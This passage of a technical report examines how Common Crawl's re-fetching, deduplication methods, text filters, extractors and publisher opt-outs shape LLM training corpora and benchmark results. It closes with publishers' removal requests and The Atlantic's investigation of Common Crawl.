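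Ostendorff acknowledges that steering the crawl by classifier could reduce the share of languages, regions and types of content that the classifiers score poorly. If a host's three sample pages scored low, the crawler would miss any better pages there. He suggests monitoring the mix of languages and reserving part of the crawl budget for broad exploration, though nobody has tested whether this would be enough.

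Another option is to judge quality separately within each language, where the Arabic seed project had mixed results. GPT-4o accepted 95.7% of the domains that native speakers had rated high quality and rejected 93.6% of those they wanted discarded. But Common Crawl reports that GPT-4o rejected 28.9% of medium-quality domains and only 23.4% of low-quality ones. A model can apparently recognise the extremes, but a crawler with a limited budget also has to rank the hosts in between.

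Links may remain useful for discovery even if they are a weak guide to quality. A directory of local newspapers might score badly as training text yet lead CCBot to hundreds of good sites. Ostendorff's simulations could not measure this, because they divided a fixed set of pages and found no new ones. The replay by Yu and colleagues did follow links. Almost all of the first 13 million or so pages that their classifier-guided crawler collected were among the oracle's choices. Its precision then fell, probably because it had run out of good pages connected to those it had already collected. Ostendorff proposes using centrality to explore and small samples to decide how deeply to crawl, but has not tried this combination.

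## What repeated crawling and deduplication do, from ablation experiments

CCBot fetches some pages once and others almost every month. A corpus builder who pools many snapshots gets many copies of some pages, and the deduplication method determines how much weight those pages get in training. Researchers study this with ablation experiments, in which they train models on datasets that differ in only one processing step and compare the models' benchmark scores.

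### Kinds of repetition

Text can repeat in the archive because CCBot fetches the same URL again in a later snapshot. The same text may also appear at several URLs, for example when newspapers run the same article or a blog adds a comment number to a post's URL. Pages that otherwise differ may also share passages such as licences, cookie notices and author bylines.

Common Crawl re-fetches some pages on purpose. Corpus builders can use its content digests to find identical captures, but they have to remove the copies and repeated passages themselves.

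Soldaini and colleagues deduplicated Dolma by URL, then by document, then by paragraph. Of the documents in their 25 snapshots, 53.2% repeated an earlier URL, mostly because CCBot had fetched the page again. Of the remaining documents, 14.9% were empty or had the same text as another document, and 18.7% of paragraphs were empty or repeated.

Many re-fetched pages have not changed. *Olmo 3* first removed exact copies within each of 104 snapshots, then compared the snapshots with one another and removed another 43% of documents, all of which must have matched text in a different snapshot. Common Crawl's digests rarely show such matches, probably because they cover the whole response instead of only the extracted text.

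### How builders find copies

The simplest deduplication method is exact hashing. A program calculates a number, the hash, from each document's text and keeps one document per hash. Like Common Crawl's digests, hashes match only if the content is identical, so the method misses near-copies.

MinHash finds near-copies. FineWeb's version first splits each page into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity $s$ of two pages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two pages combined. A 1,000-word page has 996 sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The old and new versions then share 991 of 1,001 sequences, so $s$ is 0.99. Changing about 28 scattered words reduces $s$ to 0.75.

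Comparing every pair of pages directly would take too long. The program instead uses a hash function to turn each sequence into a number and keeps only the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability $s$. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the results into 14 groups of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group. With $r$ numbers per group and $b$ groups, the probability of a match is

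$$P=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

For pages that are 75% alike, the probability of agreement in a given group is $0.75^8\approx0.10$, so the probability of a match is $1-0.90^{14}\approx0.77$. The probability of a match is about 99% for pages that are 85% alike and about 5% for pages that are half alike. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three form a cluster, even if A and C do not match directly. FineWeb keeps one random page from each cluster.

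RefinedWeb uses 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20, which gives a sharper cut-off than FineWeb's. It matches pages that are 70% alike about 30% of the time, compared with 56% in FineWeb. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues accepted the less precise cut-off for FineWeb because it needs far less computing and storage.

RefinedWeb also removes repeated passages. It joins all documents into one long text and builds a suffix array, which lists every position in that text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. This puts the positions where the same passage begins next to each other. RefinedWeb then cuts every copy of a long match, whereas MinHash keeps one. The cuts can leave broken sentences.

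Dolma and DCLM-Baseline use Bloom filters, which are long rows of bits that all start at 0. To record an item, the program calculates several positions from it and sets those bits to 1. If all the positions for a later item already contain 1, that item has probably occurred before. The filter always detects an item it has recorded, but it sometimes flags a new item as a repeat.

Dolma's filter checks whole URLs, documents and paragraphs. DCLM's filter checks sequences of 13 tokens and removes a paragraph or page if more than 80% of its sequences have appeared anywhere in the text processed so far. It can therefore remove a page pieced together from several earlier ones. MinHash would probably keep such a page.

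The corpora also differ in which pages they compare with one another, as the table shows.

| Corpus | Method | Scope of comparison | Copies left of an unchanged page that is in every snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Exact match of three-sentence spans | Its only snapshot | 1 |
| RefinedWeb | MinHash and exact substrings | 100 parts, with a list of URLs already kept | 1 |
| Dolma | Exact match with Bloom filters | All snapshots together | 1 |
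| FineWeb | MinHash | Each snapshot separately | 1 per snapshot, up to 96 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Near-match with a Bloom filter | 100 parts separately | 1 per part, up to 100 |

Li and colleagues ran MinHash across each finished corpus to measure how many near-copies remained. It would have removed none of the public part of RefinedWeb, 36% of Dolma's non-empty documents and 85% of DCLM-Baseline. DCLM-Baseline therefore averages almost seven versions of each distinct document.

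### FineWeb's experiments

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues expected that removing more duplicates would produce better models. They tested this by training models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, using two models for each version of the data to reduce the effect of chance.

*The FineWeb Datasets* first deduplicated all 96 Common Crawl snapshots together. It started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, removing pages that matched one already kept. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and reduced the total from about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. Models trained on the remaining text scored only slightly better than models trained without deduplication, and far below models trained on RefinedWeb.

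The researchers then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on this version matched those trained on RefinedWeb. The paper shows the average scores only as plotted curves, so the size of the gains can only be estimated.

To find out why global deduplication had done so poorly, the team examined the 2013-48 snapshot. About 31 billion of its tokens had survived. The team took the 460 billion that had been removed and deduplicated them within the snapshot, which left 171 billion. A model trained on this discarded text did better than one trained on the surviving text, which contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

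The order of processing explains much of this result. If a page from 2013 stayed online and CCBot fetched it again, deduplication kept the newer copy and removed the old one. The pages left in the 2013 snapshot had gone offline, changed a great deal or never been fetched again. Good pages remained in the global corpus through their newer copies, but each counted only once, the same as a list of keywords fetched once in 2013. Poor pages therefore made up a larger share of the text.

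Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters with fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. While building RefinedWeb, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues found that the largest clusters included WordPress sitemap notices, requests to enable JavaScript and pages offering domain names for sale. A page with fewer than 100 copies may simply be one that CCBot fetched in many snapshots.

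The evidence for this explanation comes from one snapshot, from the year Common Crawl changed crawlers, so other snapshots might give a different result. But the FineWeb team also tried keeping only one document per URL after deduplicating each snapshot, and this lowered benchmark scores. It removed 71.5% of the tokens, so the text had included about 3.5 captures per URL on average. Three methods of removing repeated lines across snapshots also lowered scores.

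These experiments show little about the effect of training on the same page many times. A sample of 350 billion tokens is 1.75% of the 20-trillion-token corpus, so a page with 40 copies would appear in it 0.7 times on average, and a page with one copy 0.0175 times. The models were much more likely to be trained on frequently fetched pages, but seldom on several copies of the same one. Training on the entire corpus would include all 40 copies.

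### Results for RefinedWeb and DCLM

Strict deduplication of RefinedWeb raised average accuracy on six tasks from 54.3% to 56.2% for models with 1 billion parameters trained on 27 billion tokens, and from 58.2% to 59.8% for models with 3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues also applied their deduplication to other corpora. It improved a version of OSCAR by 2.9 percentage points and The Pile by 1.1. It improved C4, which had few duplicates left, by only 0.2. It is unclear why RefinedWeb gained more from removing re-fetched pages than FineWeb did. RefinedWeb's training runs were much shorter, and its builders trained only one model on each version.

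For DCLM, Li and colleagues compared deduplication methods on a pool of 76 billion tokens. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each deduplicated version of the pool and measured performance with CORE. CORE is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Deduplication | Tokens removed | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24.7 |
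| Exact hashing | 13% | 26.0 |
| MinHash | 18% | 25.6 |
| Exact hashing and MinHash | 24% | 25.0 |
| Exact substrings | 33% | 26.6 |
| Bloom filter | 26% | 26.8 |
| Exact hashing, MinHash and exact substrings | 41% | 26.8 |

Every method beat no deduplication, but the differences between methods are too small to rank them. Exact hashing combined with MinHash scored below either method alone, probably by chance. With models of 7 billion parameters, the Bloom filter scored 45.3 and MinHash with exact substring deduplication scored 45.5.

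In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) also found little difference between deduplication methods in models with 1 billion parameters. A Bloom filter scored 47.8% and 49.2% at two settings, and the best combination of other methods scored 49.2%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether to deduplicate the text in separate parts or all together. On a tenth of the pool, they used a Bloom filter to remove duplicates, either within each of 32 parts or across all the text. Applied to the full pool, deduplicating the parts separately would leave 3.9 trillion tokens, and deduplicating all the text together would leave 1.3 trillion. Models trained on the resulting data scored 40.6 and 41.7 on CORE, respectively.

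Deduplicating all pages together therefore does not always hurt. DCLM's quality classifier ran after deduplication and may have removed the kind of poor pages that lowered FineWeb's score. A tenth of the pool also contains fewer copies of each page, so deduplication removed less of the extra weight that copies give a page.

### Separating weight from repetition

Keeping copies of a page makes it more likely to appear in a training sample and can cause a model to train on it several times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) separated these two effects by selecting 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline in different ways and training a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

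| Selection | Pages with many copies | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | More likely to appear, rarely repeated | 44.4 |
| One copy of each document, then random | No more likely to appear | 41.7 |
| Random clusters with all their copies | Repeated as in the full corpus | 34.1 |
| Only documents with at least 7 copies, one copy of each | The only pages included | 45.8 |

Giving more weight to pages with many copies improved the model, but training on all the copies made it much worse. Training on one copy of each page that had at least seven copies worked well, even though this discarded more than 96% of the documents. Global deduplication may lower scores less than it appears from the table, since a dataset deduplicated with another group's software scored 43.6.

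Small experiments can miss the harm from repetition because near-copies make up a larger share of larger pools. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of DCLM-Baseline when they built it from a small pool and 83% when they used 20 times as many WARC files. As snapshots are added, the amount of unique text therefore grows more slowly than the token count.

Moderate repetition can be worthwhile. Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over a less strictly filtered dataset ten times as large, provided they increased weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small. With a single pass, the original DCLM-Baseline scored 55.0 on CORE and a deduplicated version scored 53.3. With ten passes, the deduplicated version led by 49.5 to 49.0, so removing copies may matter more when developers repeat their data.

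### The re-fetching schedule as a weighting of pages

Suppose CCBot fetches 100 prominent pages in each of 40 snapshots and 900 obscure pages only once. All 1,000 pages have the same length and never change. If a builder deduplicates each snapshot separately, the prominent pages contribute 4,000 copies and the obscure ones 900. The prominent pages are then 82% of the text, although they are only 10% of the distinct pages.

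Common Crawl's re-fetching schedule sets the weights, so nobody at Common Crawl or on the builder's team has to judge the prominent pages to be more useful. Paris and colleagues calculate a page's expected number of fetches by multiplying its lifetime, measured in crawls, by the crawler's coverage. The number of copies depends partly on how long a page stays online and partly on how often Common Crawl selects it. Pages in the permanent core of domains that CCBot visits in every crawl tend to be copied more.

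Splitting the text into parts barely changes these weights. If a builder spreads 40 identical copies at random over 100 parts, as in DCLM-Baseline, and deduplicates each part separately, about 33 copies will remain.

The benchmark results suggest that frequently fetched pages are better on average, but in Ostendorff's simulations, links were a poor guide to quality. Both findings can be true if useful pages stay online longer than spam. No experiment has compared pages that were online for the same length of time but that CCBot fetched at different rates, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from Common Crawl's choices about what to fetch.

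Global deduplication keeps one copy of every unchanged page, so the prominent pages in the example fall back to 10% of the text. But near-copy methods do not remove a page whose text has changed enough, so a newspaper's home page can still appear many times. Keeping one document per URL removes those extra versions too, but it also discards different articles that appeared at the same address.

Deduplication also changes the age of a corpus, depending on which copy of a page is kept. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) kept the newest copy of each page, and fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained.

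Global deduplication also takes a lot of memory and computation. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes rewriting the standard MinHash software because it ran out of memory on a dataset of about a trillion tokens. The rewritten version still needed 64 processor cores and 1.4 TB of memory at its peak. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues split RefinedWeb into 100 parts because they could not process it all at once.

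### Choosing the number of copies

Some recent builders remove duplicates globally, record the number of copies and then decide how often to repeat each document. *K2-V2* repeats web documents 3 times if they had 2 to 5 copies, 5 times if they had 6 to 100, 8 times if they had 101 to 1,000 and 10 times if they had more. The developers chose these numbers using judgment and small experiments. In the example above, the prominent pages would each appear 5 times and make up 36% of the text. Documents found only once supply about 35% of the web text in the K2-V2 mix.

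In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used both copy counts and signs of quality to decide how many times to repeat each document. They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens in each of nine languages. The gain from deduplication varied widely between languages, but restoring copies helped even where deduplication had helped little.

Fang and colleagues got their best result, 46.1 on CORE, by keeping one copy of each document that ranked high both in number of copies and on DCLM's quality classifier. When they had too little distinct text to avoid repetition, they did best by repeating higher-scoring documents more, up to five copies each. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) similarly treats the number of copies as one sign of quality among many.

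However, the number of copies is an ambiguous sign. *LLM360 K2* (2025) notes that a document may recur because people repost a good article, because websites share a template, or because Common Crawl fetched the same page more than once. The count alone cannot distinguish an article that 40 websites reprinted from a page that CCBot fetched 40 times.

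## How much the crawl matters to a trained model, from training experiments

The deduplication experiments kept the crawl fixed and changed one later step. Most training experiments on web text work this way, because researchers can reprocess a stored snapshot but cannot recrawl the web as it was in 2019. Two other designs come closer to testing the crawl itself, one by training separate models on separate snapshots and the other by removing data from sites that refuse crawlers.

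### One pool of pages, different filters

Li and colleagues designed DCLM to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model. At each scale, all participants use the same model architecture, training settings and number of training tokens. The scales range from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens to 7 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. Participants can change only the training text, so a better score should be due to better text or chance.

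The main score is CORE, which adjusts for guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25% right, so a model that gets 40% right scores $(40-25)/(100-25)=0.20$, or 20 points. One percentage point of accuracy on such a test is therefore worth 1.33 CORE points.

Li and colleagues also trained models on published corpora. The table gives scores for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on about 138 billion tokens.

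| Corpus | CORE |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 41.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 |

The comparison includes FineWeb's educational subset but not FineWeb itself. The ten-point gap between C4 and DCLM-Baseline overstates the effect of filtering, partly because the last two scores come from a later set of runs. In an earlier test at the same size, a model trained on text selected by DCLM's classifier scored 41.0, and different training settings probably explain most of the gap between that and 44.1. The corpora also come from different snapshots, and Dolma includes code and scientific papers.

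Tests within DCLM's own pool avoid the problem of different snapshots. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM's reproduction of RefinedWeb scored 27.5. Selecting pages from that dataset with the fastText classifier raised the score to 30.2, while instead keeping the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank lowered it to 26.1. A crawler can use measures like PageRank before it downloads a page.

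Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReScraper*, applied the rules of C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb to a single pool of 18.0 million English pages from DCLM, using the same extractor and deduplication each time. They also tested ReScraper, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that replaces both the extractor and the rules. It removes menus and other clutter from a page, then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites what remains. The table gives CORE scores for three model sizes.

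| Processing | Distinct tokens left | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 17.7 billion | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| C4 rules | 5.1 billion | 13.7 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 7.0 billion | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| FineWeb rules | 5.2 billion | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 billion | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

ReScraper came first at every size, but the best set of fixed rules changed from FineWeb's to RefinedWeb's as the models grew. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Yu and colleagues trained the smallest model five times on the same text with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a gap of less than a point between two single runs is weak evidence.

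The size of the pool also affected the ranking. The 2.8-billion-parameter models trained on 55.9 billion tokens, so they made about 11 passes over the 5.1 billion tokens that C4's rules kept, but only about 3 over the unfiltered text. This repetition may explain why C4's rules did worse than no rules at the two larger sizes. With more snapshots, a corpus builder could filter just as strictly and repeat less, so the amount that CCBot fetches influences how strict a filter can usefully be.

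An average can also hide losses on particular skills. Among models with 1.4 billion parameters, the one trained on unfiltered text scored 18.0 on symbolic problem solving, compared with 16.7 for the one trained on text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, 12.6 with C4's and 11.1 with FineWeb's. The curly-bracket rule that C4 and FineWeb share may account for part of the difference.

Fixed rules seem to discard a lot of useful text. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to assess 5,000 pages, and it labeled 31 to 65% of the pages that each rule dropped as worth keeping.

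More recent methods recover some of this text. *Nemotron-CC* reports a gain of more than 5 points over DCLM on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, for 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. Liang, who built Atlantic-CC, compared model-written training text with the output of DCLM's and Nemotron-CC's methods on a fixed pool. Models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters trained on the model-written text reached up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte.

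Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using a model's predictions, so a lower value means better prediction. A fall of 12.9% would take a model from 0.80 to about 0.70. Data from Liang's faster chain of small models lowered the best result by a further 5.3 to 9.1% at the two larger sizes. These percentages have no fixed equivalent in CORE points, so they do not show how far Atlantic-CC would lead in the tables above.

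### Text extractors

Li and colleagues compared text extractors by filtering each one's output with RefinedWeb's rules and training 1.4-billion-parameter models on the result. Models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made WET text scored 20.7, compared with 24.1 for Resiliparse and 24.5 for Trafilatura. Using either extractor instead of the WET text raised the score by more than 3 points, about as much as DCLM's classifier added to RefinedWeb. The choice between the two extractors made little difference.

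Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Resiliparse, Trafilatura, jusText and Dripper, which is a small language model. When they applied RefinedWeb's rules after each tool, scores varied by 1.9 CORE points in models with 400 million parameters but only 0.3 points in models with 1.4 billion. When they switched off ReScraper's own extraction step, leaving menus on every page, the larger model's score fell from 27.3 to 22.8, so removing the clutter evidently matters much more than which good tool is used.

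Extractors with similar average scores can still fail badly on individual pages. Resiliparse extracted only a sidebar of trending headlines from a news article about climate change and water in Africa. On a page about a business jet, it ran table cells together, so the year of the first flight and the number built became one string of digits. CCBot fetched both pages successfully, but a model trained on this output learns nothing from the article and little from the table.

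### The same processing, different snapshots

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an online report that accompanies the dataset, describes an experiment on the 96 snapshots that Penedo and colleagues pooled. The team had noticed during other tests that some snapshots produced better models than others, so they trained two models with about 1.8 billion parameters on each snapshot. Training all 192 models took more than 60,000 hours of GPU time.

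The team trained two models on each snapshot, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens drawn after basic filtering and deduplication. To reduce the influence of chance, the team averaged the benchmark scores of both models over their last three checkpoints.

Models trained on some snapshots scored far worse than those trained on others. Hugging Face charts the scores but gives no figure for the overall spread. To explain the differences, the team examined the most common URLs in each snapshot and checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the text, but found nothing conclusive.

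The team also asked whether text written by chatbots had helped models trained on the latest snapshots score well. No reliable test for such text exists, so they counted phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". These phrases became much more common in snapshots taken after early 2023. This suggests that the amount of machine-written text then on the web did the models no serious harm, but it doesn't show that the text improved them.

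Because the processing was the same throughout, the differences must come from what CCBot collected. But the web and the crawler both changed between 2013 and 2024. Common Crawl moved from donated URL lists to harmonic centrality, and staff made mistakes, such as a faulty exclusion list that blocked co.uk addresses. Comparing snapshots from just before and after a known crawler change would better separate these two causes, since the web changes little in a month or two.

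The experiment also cannot detect a bias that all the snapshots share. If Common Crawl's page budgets have kept most of a large but poorly linked archive out of every snapshot, all 192 models were trained without those pages, and comparing their scores cannot show the effect of leaving them out.

### Removing the sites that refuse crawlers

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* measures how much a model's performance drops when its developers respect opt-outs. The researchers, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zürich, call this drop the data compliance gap. From FineWeb-Edu, they removed every document whose site, as of January 2025, blocked all crawlers from the page or blocked at least one of 11 specific crawlers, including CCBot. This removed 8% of the tokens. Some of the removed documents came from sites that allowed CCBot but blocked other companies' crawlers.

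The team then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut about another 4% of the tokens, to simulate a future in which all news sites opt out. Because all three models trained on 100 billion tokens, the experiment tests the effect of replacing text from the removed sites with other educational text. It does not measure the effect of having less text to train on.

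The table gives the average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. It also lists a separate score for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

| Training text | All ten tests | WinoGrande | Other nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Opted-out sites removed | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| News publishers also removed | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

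The model trained without the opted-out sites had a slightly higher average score, entirely because of WinoGrande. On the other nine tests it was slightly behind, scoring lower on five, higher on two and the same on two. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing gets 50%, and there is no obvious reason why removing these sites would help. The model's gain of more than 5 points on that test was probably chance. The general tests therefore give no evidence of a gain or of a sizeable loss. The printed average for the third model looks slightly too low, since its ten scores average 42.75.

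These benchmarks are also poor at detecting a small loss. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the model trained on the full corpus scored 20.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, so removing text from the corpus could not lower its score much.

The team found clearer losses with Pinocchio, a benchmark that divides factual knowledge into categories. The model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts that Wikipedia presents in tables, lists or databases, and on false statements written to mislead language models. The researchers suggest that many of the opted-out scientific and medical pages contain structured information, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Removing all news publishers did not lower scores on political claims or on facts that change over time, where the team had expected newspapers to matter most.

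A different experiment provides evidence that losing opted-out sites reduces a model's medical knowledge. The researchers first trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens without those sites. They then continued training for another 100 billion tokens, either on the same kind of text or with pages from nine opted-out medical sites, including WebMD and Healthline, added back. The medical pages raised the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on Pinocchio's health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9.

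Adding back news pages instead left PubMedQA at 61.2, and adding back mathematics and science pages left it at 61.6, so the medical result is distinguishable from noise. But a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, did not reproduce it. PubMedQA fell from 57.4 to 57.0 in that version, and the health and science score rose by only 0.6 points.

The nine sites also added little text, about 10 billion tokens to the other 4.5 trillion in the corpus. Mixed in that proportion, they would make up about 0.2% of the final 100 billion tokens, or 220 million. A gain of around 2 points from so little text is possible if the pages hold facts that are rare elsewhere, but it was measured in single training runs and needs to be replicated.

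### Republished text

Removing a site does not remove all its text. The Swiss team searched both versions of the corpus for documents that share a run of 50 words or word pieces with pages from the New York Times, the medical news site Medical Xpress or the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The removal cut the share of matching documents by only about 25% for the New York Times (from 0.354% to 0.267%), 9% for Medical Xpress and 35% for Stack Exchange.

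Many of the remaining New York Times matches were copies or long quotations on other sites. One personal website had republished a full article about a quantum computing laboratory. Medical Xpress had taken announcements from sources such as Stanford's medical school, and the same text appeared on sites that allow crawling. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly passages that users had quoted from elsewhere, including lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that are also on Wikiquote.

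Copies like these help explain why the average score hardly moved. A model can also learn about an event from several independent reports, and the benchmarks tend to test facts that many pages repeat. The model is more likely to miss details that only one outlet reported.

To look for such losses, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, write 1,000 four-option questions based on New York Times articles. The model trained on the full corpus got 28.9% right, and the one trained without the opted-out sites got 27.5%. A model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, also without those sites, got 30.2%, so more training on other text made up for the small loss. But the questions do not isolate what only the newspaper reported, since DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% of them correctly without seeing the articles.

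### Comparing the effects

The ten tests in the opt-out study differ from CORE's 22 tasks, but applying the same adjustment for guessing makes the scores more comparable. After the adjustment, the model trained on the full corpus averages 20.1 and the model trained without the opted-out sites averages 20.7. Without WinoGrande, the averages are 21.8 and 21.4. Removing the sites therefore changed the average by about half a point, and whether it rose or fell depends on whether WinoGrande is included.

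In the ReScraper experiments, which used models of almost the same size, RefinedWeb's rules beat C4's by 4.0 CORE points, and ReScraper beat unfiltered text by 4.8. Changing the filter thus changed the average score roughly eight times as much as removing the sites that refuse crawlers. The differences between FineWeb's snapshots show up clearly in averages over two models, but they can't be compared with these effects without exact scores.

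The comparison is still uneven because the experiments changed the text by very different amounts. C4's rules removed 71% of the tokens in the pool and RefinedWeb's removed 60%, while the opt-outs removed 8%. Filters are also designed to remove bad text, whereas site owners block crawlers for reasons that have little to do with benchmark scores. The small effect of today's opt-outs does not imply that changing the crawl's seeds or page budgets would also have little effect.

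The effects of filtering and crawl coverage may also change differently as training continues. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish data selection that raises the best result a model can reach from selection that only gets it there with less data. They find that when ordinary training already aims at the target, selection can only reduce the data needed to reach the best result. Some of the gap between filters could therefore close with more training on new text, but that training cannot supply a fact that appears only on pages CCBot never fetched.

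### Larger models, other languages and other crawlers

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Larger models memorise more, as the Swiss team notes, so they might lose more when rare facts disappear from their training text. The team also considered its models too small to test reliably on mathematics and science, where questions often require reasoning.

The experiments also use mostly English training text and English tests, so they cannot show what a model would gain from more Amharic pages, or what a Polish model would lose if the large Polish shop platforms blocked CCBot.

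Multiple-choice tests measure little of a model's style or viewpoint. Removing the opted-out sites from FineWeb-Edu reduced its share of news articles and increased its share of personal blogs, but the average test score did not reflect the change. The partisan shift that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reported in FineWeb could likewise affect how a model describes a political dispute without changing its answers to science questions.

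A direct test of the crawler would run two crawlers with different policies for the same number of fetches, pass their pages through the same extractor and filter, and train the same model on each result. Nobody appears to have done this on the live web. The closest substitute is the Craw4LLM simulation, which applied the same classifier to equal numbers of pages from a link-ordered crawl and a random one. However, it simulated both crawls on a fixed collection of pages. Ostendorff worked with Common Crawl's own pages but did not train models on the selections.

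A live test could be fairly small. The 18 million English pages in the ReScraper study were enough to train the smallest models with little repeated text. About 45% of Common Crawl's text records are in English, so each crawler would need to fetch roughly 40 million pages, less than 2% of a monthly snapshot. But the researchers would have to spread those fetches over hosts of every rank, because two crawlers that both fetched only from the best-linked sites would return much the same pages.

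## What happens when owners ask for removal, from reported cases

Blocking CCBot doesn't remove earlier captures from the archive, so owners who want those deleted have to ask Common Crawl. By then, Common Crawl has published the captures, and others may have copied them, made corpora from them and trained models on those corpora.

Deleting a page is laborious even in Common Crawl's own copy. A snapshot has roughly 90,000 WARC files, judging by the size of Ostendorff's sample. Each file holds tens of thousands of pages, and an index records the file and position of every capture. To remove one article, Common Crawl would have to rewrite both the WARC file and the WET file that holds the extracted text, correct the index, and repeat this for every snapshot that contains the article. Its experimental copy on Hugging Face would need the same changes.

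Even if Common Crawl removed an article, corpora already derived from its archive, such as C4, would still contain it. According to Rights Alliance's *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content* (2024), users downloaded C4 from Hugging Face almost 200,000 times in July and August 2024. Many were probably repeat downloads, but Common Crawl cannot delete anything from users' copies.

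A trained model doesn't store pages as separate items that can be deleted, so the only sure way to remove their influence is to train the model again without them. For future models, developers can leave an owner's old pages out of the training data, as the Apertus team did for sites that had since opted out.

### The requests that The Atlantic checked

The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in connection with the copyright suit it filed against OpenAI at the end of 2023. The Rights Alliance, which enforces copyright for Danish publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request on behalf of several Danish media companies. In September 2024, the Alliance announced that Common Crawl had stopped crawling the companies' sites and would review its existing datasets to remove their content.

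On 4 November 2025, The Atlantic published an investigation by Reisner, who had compared Common Crawl's statements with the contents of its archive. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Common Crawl had agreed to remove the Times's articles and had confirmed the Danish request, but Reisner found that content from both was still available.

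The search tool on Common Crawl's website could return "no captures" for pages that were still in the WARC files, so a publisher who used it to check on a removal might have concluded that the articles were gone. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*, Reisner wrote that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers and "masking the actual contents of its archives".

The evidence that the articles remained is strong, because the archive is public and anyone can repeat the check. Whether Common Crawl deceived anyone is harder to establish, since that depends on what its staff told each publisher and what they knew at the time. The Atlantic also has an interest in the dispute. News/Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), from a trade body for news and magazine publishers, lists the magazine among those that had separately sent Common Crawl legal opt-out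 requests.

Reisner also wrote that Common Crawl had opened a "back door" through which AI companies could train on paywalled articles. Common Crawl replied that CCBot does not log in to websites or evade access restrictions. Both accounts can be accurate, because some news sites send the whole article to every visitor and rely on a script in the browser to hide it from non-subscribers. A crawler that stores the server's response without running the script gets the full text.

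### What Common Crawl does with a request

Common Crawl answered the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). It said that WARC is an immutable format, so staff cannot edit the files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, they filter the affected URLs out of later crawls and block access to them through the public search tools and indexes. Common Crawl denied lying to publishers and said nobody there had ever claimed that removal was instantaneous or complete. It attributed the "no captures" answer to how it generates its indexes, which do not reflect everything in storage.

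Hiding a page from the index does little to keep it out of training data, because teams like those behind C4 and FineWeb process snapshots in bulk and don't need to look up single pages. Hiding it mostly affects people who do, such as researchers studying particular sites and publishers checking whether their articles are still there.

Common Crawl has a reasonable motive for leaving old files alone. Researchers who cite a snapshot expect others to be able to download the same data, and a rewritten file would no longer match the copies people already have. But "cannot" seems too strong. In the same post, Common Crawl says the size of the archive makes real-time deletion "technically complex", which suggests that deletion would be slow and expensive but possible. The News/Media Alliance points out that Common Crawl's terms of use reserve the right to remove any crawled content at any time.

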